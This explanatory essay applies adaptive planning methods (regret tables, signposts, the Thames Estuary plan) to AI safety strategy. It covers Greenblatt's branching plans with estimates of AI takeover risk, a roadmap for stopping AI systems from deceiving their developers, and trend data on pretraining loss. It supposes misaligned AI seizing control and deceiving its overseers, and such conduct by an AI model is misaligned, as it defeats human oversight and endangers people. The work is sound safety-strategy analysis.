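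*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* examines a plan from Google in a similar way and lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. One could fail, for instance, if people need to make moral progress before they can specify how AI should behave, and AI systems that aren't yet aligned can't help with that. The essay recommends relying on conditions that can be met in more than one way. For example, Google's plan needs an early AI system to help align later ones, which could work if people can align the early system, if they can easily spot its misalignment, or if it doesn't need to be aligned at all.

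Planners can only examine assumptions that somebody has noticed. To find unstated ones, they can take each action in the plan and ask what would have to be true for it to make sense. But people who share a belief may still not think of it as an assumption.

### Doing tolerably well in many futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in 2003, relies more on computers. Analysts run a proposed strategy through a simulation hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. They then look for what the failures have in common, revise the strategy and run it again. They want a strategy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best one for any of them.

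RAND researchers tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. They found that the agency's plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground, all at once. The agency could then prepare for that specific combination, which it might have missed if it had considered only a handful of scenarios.

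The method needs a reasonable simulation. Engineers know a good deal about how rainfall and pipes affect a water supply, but nobody has a tested model of how governments and companies will respond to more capable AI. Thousands of runs of a bad model would give a false impression of thoroughness. AI safety planners can still apply the same logic to a small table, as long as they treat the numbers as guesses.

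The invented scores below show how well three plans would do in three futures. Regret, in brackets, is how far a plan's score falls below the best score in that future.

| Plan | Governments cooperate | A careful company has a clear lead | Neither happens | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty plan | 9 (0) | 2 (5) | 1 (2) | 5 |
| Company-lead plan | 4 (5) | 7 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 |
| Mixed plan | 6 (3) | 5 (2) | 3 (0) | 3 |
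| Mixed plan, if dividing the effort weakens it | 3 (6) | 2 (5) | 3 (0) | 6 |

A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose the mixed plan in the third row, although it is the best plan in only one future. But if dividing the effort cuts the mixed plan's scores to those in the last row, it becomes the worst of the three by this measure. If its third score stays the same, it remains the best choice only if it scores more than 4 when governments cooperate and more than 2 when a careful company leads.

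Hedging works when half the effort achieves close to half the result. A program that trains 100 testers instead of 200 is still useful, but half a treaty campaign may produce no treaty. The parts of a mixed plan can also work against each other, as when a group lobbies governments to restrain a company while helping that company stay ahead. A funder considering such a plan should ask how much each part would achieve with the money available.

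The fallback also has to work under the conditions that make the main plan fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for alignment techniques, which the field increasingly combines because each one is imperfect.

Choosing by largest regret also ignores probabilities. If the three futures were equally likely, the original mixed plan would have the best average score, at 4.7. If governments had an 80 percent chance of cooperating and the other futures 10 percent each, the treaty plan would average 7.5 and the mixed plan 5.6. The result can also depend on plans that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a plan that scores 12 when governments cooperate and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 7, so it loses. But adding it raises the mixed plan's largest regret to 6 and leaves the treaty plan's at 5, so the treaty plan now wins. Regret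 is therefore useful for finding a plan's weaknesses, but it is a poor way to choose between closely matched plans.

### Switching instead of splitting

People can sometimes avoid dividing their effort by waiting. Suppose they start with work that both the treaty plan and the company-lead plan need, watch a signpost, and then put everything into whichever plan suits the future that seems to be arriving. Starting late lowers their score by one point. If they read the signpost correctly, they score 8 when governments cooperate and 6 when a careful company leads, compared with 6 and 5 for the original mixed plan. If they misread it, they score 3 and 1 respectively. Waiting scores higher on average than the mixed plan in both futures only if they misread the signpost less than one time in five.

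In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands published a method for planning such switches, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each possible action, planners work out the conditions in which it would no longer meet their goal. They then draw a map, like a metro map, that shows which other actions could take over at that point and which would no longer be available. Finally, they choose signposts and triggers, which must give them enough time to switch.

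Suppose a sea wall can cope with a 50 cm rise in sea level and a replacement takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, work has to start when it has risen 35 cm. At 2 cm a year, work has to start at 20 cm. So planners need to track how quickly conditions are changing as well as how far they have changed.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used this approach for more than a decade. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from tidal floods since 1982, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. In 2012, England's Environment Agency published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which set out what to maintain and improve in the first 25 years and described several options for later in the century. The plan didn't commit the country to a new barrier immediately, but it recommended protecting land that future defences might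 need.

The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences, building along the estuary and how often the Barrier closes. It checks them about every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten.

The first full review led to an updated plan in 2023, which brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls there would let operators close the Barrier less often, leaving more time for maintenance. The update also called for a decision on the Barrier's long-term future by 2040, so that an improved or new barrier could be working by 2070.

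This is good evidence that a public body can keep an adaptive plan going through several changes of government, and change an important date in response to its measurements. It is weaker evidence that people will make the expensive switch when the time comes, because London hasn't reached that point yet.

The estuary is also an unusually good place for this kind of plan. Sea level is easy to measure, nobody gains by hiding it, and one agency is in charge of the plan. Even after the review brought the deadline forward by 15 years, there were 27 years left to do the work. But even there, the signposts aren't always clear. In the winter of 2013–14 the Barrier closed 50 times, about as many as engineers think it can reliably manage in a year. Most of those closures were because of rivers swollen by heavy rain, so they were weak evidence of the long-term rise in the sea.

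### Greenblatt's branches

The best-known branching plan in AI safety depends on how much governments and companies are willing to do. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of political will, labelled Plan A to Plan E. The table includes Greenblatt's rough estimates of how likely each level is and how likely AI systems would be to take control from people at that level.

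| Plan | Conditions | Time for safety work | Priorities | Chance of these conditions | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research and slow, controlled progress | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | Concentrated safety research | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company will spend its own lead on safety | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and imperfect handover to AI | 25% | 20% |
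| D | A small team inside a company cares, but the company mostly doesn't | Little or none | Cheap safeguards, useful research from AI, and preparing for a handover | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | None | Increasing political will | 15% | 75% |

Together these figures give an overall risk of about 38 percent, more than half of which comes from Plan D. Greenblatt therefore thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the people who run and work at AI companies especially important. Greenblatt has since sharply raised the estimated risk under Plan A, the best branch, to about 19 percent.

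Classifying plans this way helps people avoid preparing only for a world they would like. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines the conditions of Plan D, in which ten employees worry about misaligned AI at a company that talks about the problem but does little about it. They might have 3 percent of the company's computing power, and the company will soon drop any safeguard that gets in their colleagues' way. Some readers thought this was too optimistic. One said the employees would probably get 0.3 percent, and argued that almost nothing useful leaves other people's work unaffected. If that is right, research on safeguards that need few resources is even more valuable, because these employees would have no time to develop their own.

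Plan B has a different weakness. It works only if the US government has a lead of one to three years to use for safety and China doesn't catch up in the meantime, and political will in Washington can't guarantee either. Which plan applies also depends partly on what people in the field do. If advocates treat Plan D as settled and stop trying to persuade politicians, they make Plans A and B less likely.

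Greenblatt's scheme doesn't assign anyone to decide which branch applies, and in 2026 people could find evidence for at least three of them. The US government suspended a leading model, which suggests it has some of the will that Plan B needs. Anthropic delayed a training run to work on safety, as a company might in Plan C. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, which looks more like Plan D. Different companies can also be in different branches at the same time.

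One reader of Shlegeris's essay pointed out that a company can't easily tell when a rival has overtaken it, because both keep important information private. If two companies each believe they have a six-month lead, each may plan to pause near the end of the race and then discover that it has no lead. The reader suggested finding ways for companies to prove they are ahead without revealing anything that would help rivals catch up, and combining this with binding promises to give way.

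A later roadmap for Plan C adds points at which a company should change what it does. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company should prepare until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive. It should then put more effort into preventing its AI systems from deceiving it and getting useful safety work out of them. Once the systems are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, it should stop making them more capable and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy before handing over to them.

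The roadmap includes reasons to depart from this sequence. For example, the company should pause earlier if it can't control systems that capable, or if its lead is unusually large. These exceptions make the roadmap more adaptable, but a company that wanted to continue might always find a reason to. The roadmap is presented as a very rough draft, and it says a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it. It also predicts that real companies will pass the thresholds without stopping.

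### Would a yearly review have been quick enough?

Data from OpenAI offer a way to test whether signposts can keep up with AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

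*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

If AI safety groups had agreed to review their plans every January, they would have seen nothing in January 2026, because the break came a month later. By the next review, the loss would have been falling at 7.1 times its earlier pace for 11 months, a drop that used to take about six and a half years (11 × 7.1 ≈ 78 months). Under Plan C, where a company has a lead of two to nine months, the whole lead could begin and end between two reviews.

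A trigger tied to the measurement would have been quicker. The groups could have agreed to meet whenever the loss fell by 0.05 within six months, more than four times the old pace. At the new pace, this would have happened after about four months, around June 2026. They could also have met after each new model. OpenAI's 13 models came out about every four months on average, and reviews would become more frequent if releases sped up.

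But people outside OpenAI couldn't have used either trigger, because the company published nothing until 22 November, about nine months after the break. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) called the publication "great and rare transparency". Prompt access to the data would therefore have mattered more to outsiders than frequent meetings.

Public measurements have also been slow to detect changes in the pace of AI progress. METR's first report on the length of tasks that AI can complete, published in 2025, estimated that this length doubled every seven months. The report noted a possible speedup in 2024, but the evidence for it was only six data points. METR's 2026 update confirmed the speedup, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The doubling time for recent models was about three and a half months, which means roughly tenfold growth a year instead of just over threefold.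 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It made this assessment in November 2026, about a year after the change began.

So a yearly review would probably not have caught the change in time for any action that has to happen within months. Yearly may still be often enough for things that change slowly, such as laws and public opinion, as long as people also meet after an election or a new law. Some preparations, such as the verification technology in *AI 2040*, take so long that no signpost of this kind can help.

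### What did the signpost mean?

Even a signal that arrives promptly can have several explanations, each calling for a different response. If progress has sped up because AI is accelerating its own development, it may speed up again, and people would need to act quickly. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives another possible explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. The timing fits, because an OpenAI executive had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If so, the pace might soon settle down.

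The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about broader capabilities in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had one speed-up, so Anthropic may have been late to adopt the large-scale reasoning training that had helped OpenAI.

The break could also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord. The post expresses doubt about it, but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces.

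Other measures give mixed results. A METR note of 5 December discusses why the loss broke its trend when two broad indexes of capability didn't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One possibility is that models differ in how well they use longer answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on several measures, but none on a test that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

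Planners can make such a signal more useful by writing down the rival explanations and what each one predicts. If OpenAI was only catching up, its next few models should bring smaller improvements. If AI is driving the progress, the improvements should continue or grow. But finding out would take months, and at the 2026 pace, loss improves as much in three months as it previously did in about 21.

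A plan can sensibly use different triggers for different actions. A meeting takes little time, so an ambiguous signal is enough to call one. A long pause is much more disruptive, so companies will want stronger evidence first. When the evidence falls between these levels, people can take steps that are easy to reverse, such as moving some researchers to safety work for three months.

### From a signpost to a limit

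Pachocki wants developers to go further and agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI by a specified amount. This has the form of an adaptive plan, in which one measurement triggers an action and another ends it.

One problem is that loss covers only the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss data, but argued that a limit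 on loss would need other measures alongside it. Otherwise, companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or use the delay to find better training methods.

Companies could also make a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its measured loss is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle with less obvious cases. For instance, training a model to predict several words at once would change what its loss means, and a company could have a legitimate reason to do it.

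Better methods would also accumulate while the limit was in force, so a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once and return to nearly the level it would have reached without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and companies could improve the standard later. They would prefer to limit research on better methods too. They also want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies comply, since Pachocki doesn't name one.

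The choice of judge matters most when a company reaches the limit, because that is when it has the strongest reason to reinterpret or rewrite the limit, as Anthropic did with some of its safety commitments. Planners can't forbid all changes, since some thresholds turn out to be badly designed. But they could require a company to propose any change well before it expects to reach the limit, and let outsiders decide whether to accept it. They could also agree, for example, that training stays paused if the judges haven't decided within 30 days. A company that wanted to continue would then have a reason to produce evidence quickly, whereas it would benefit from delay if training continued by default.
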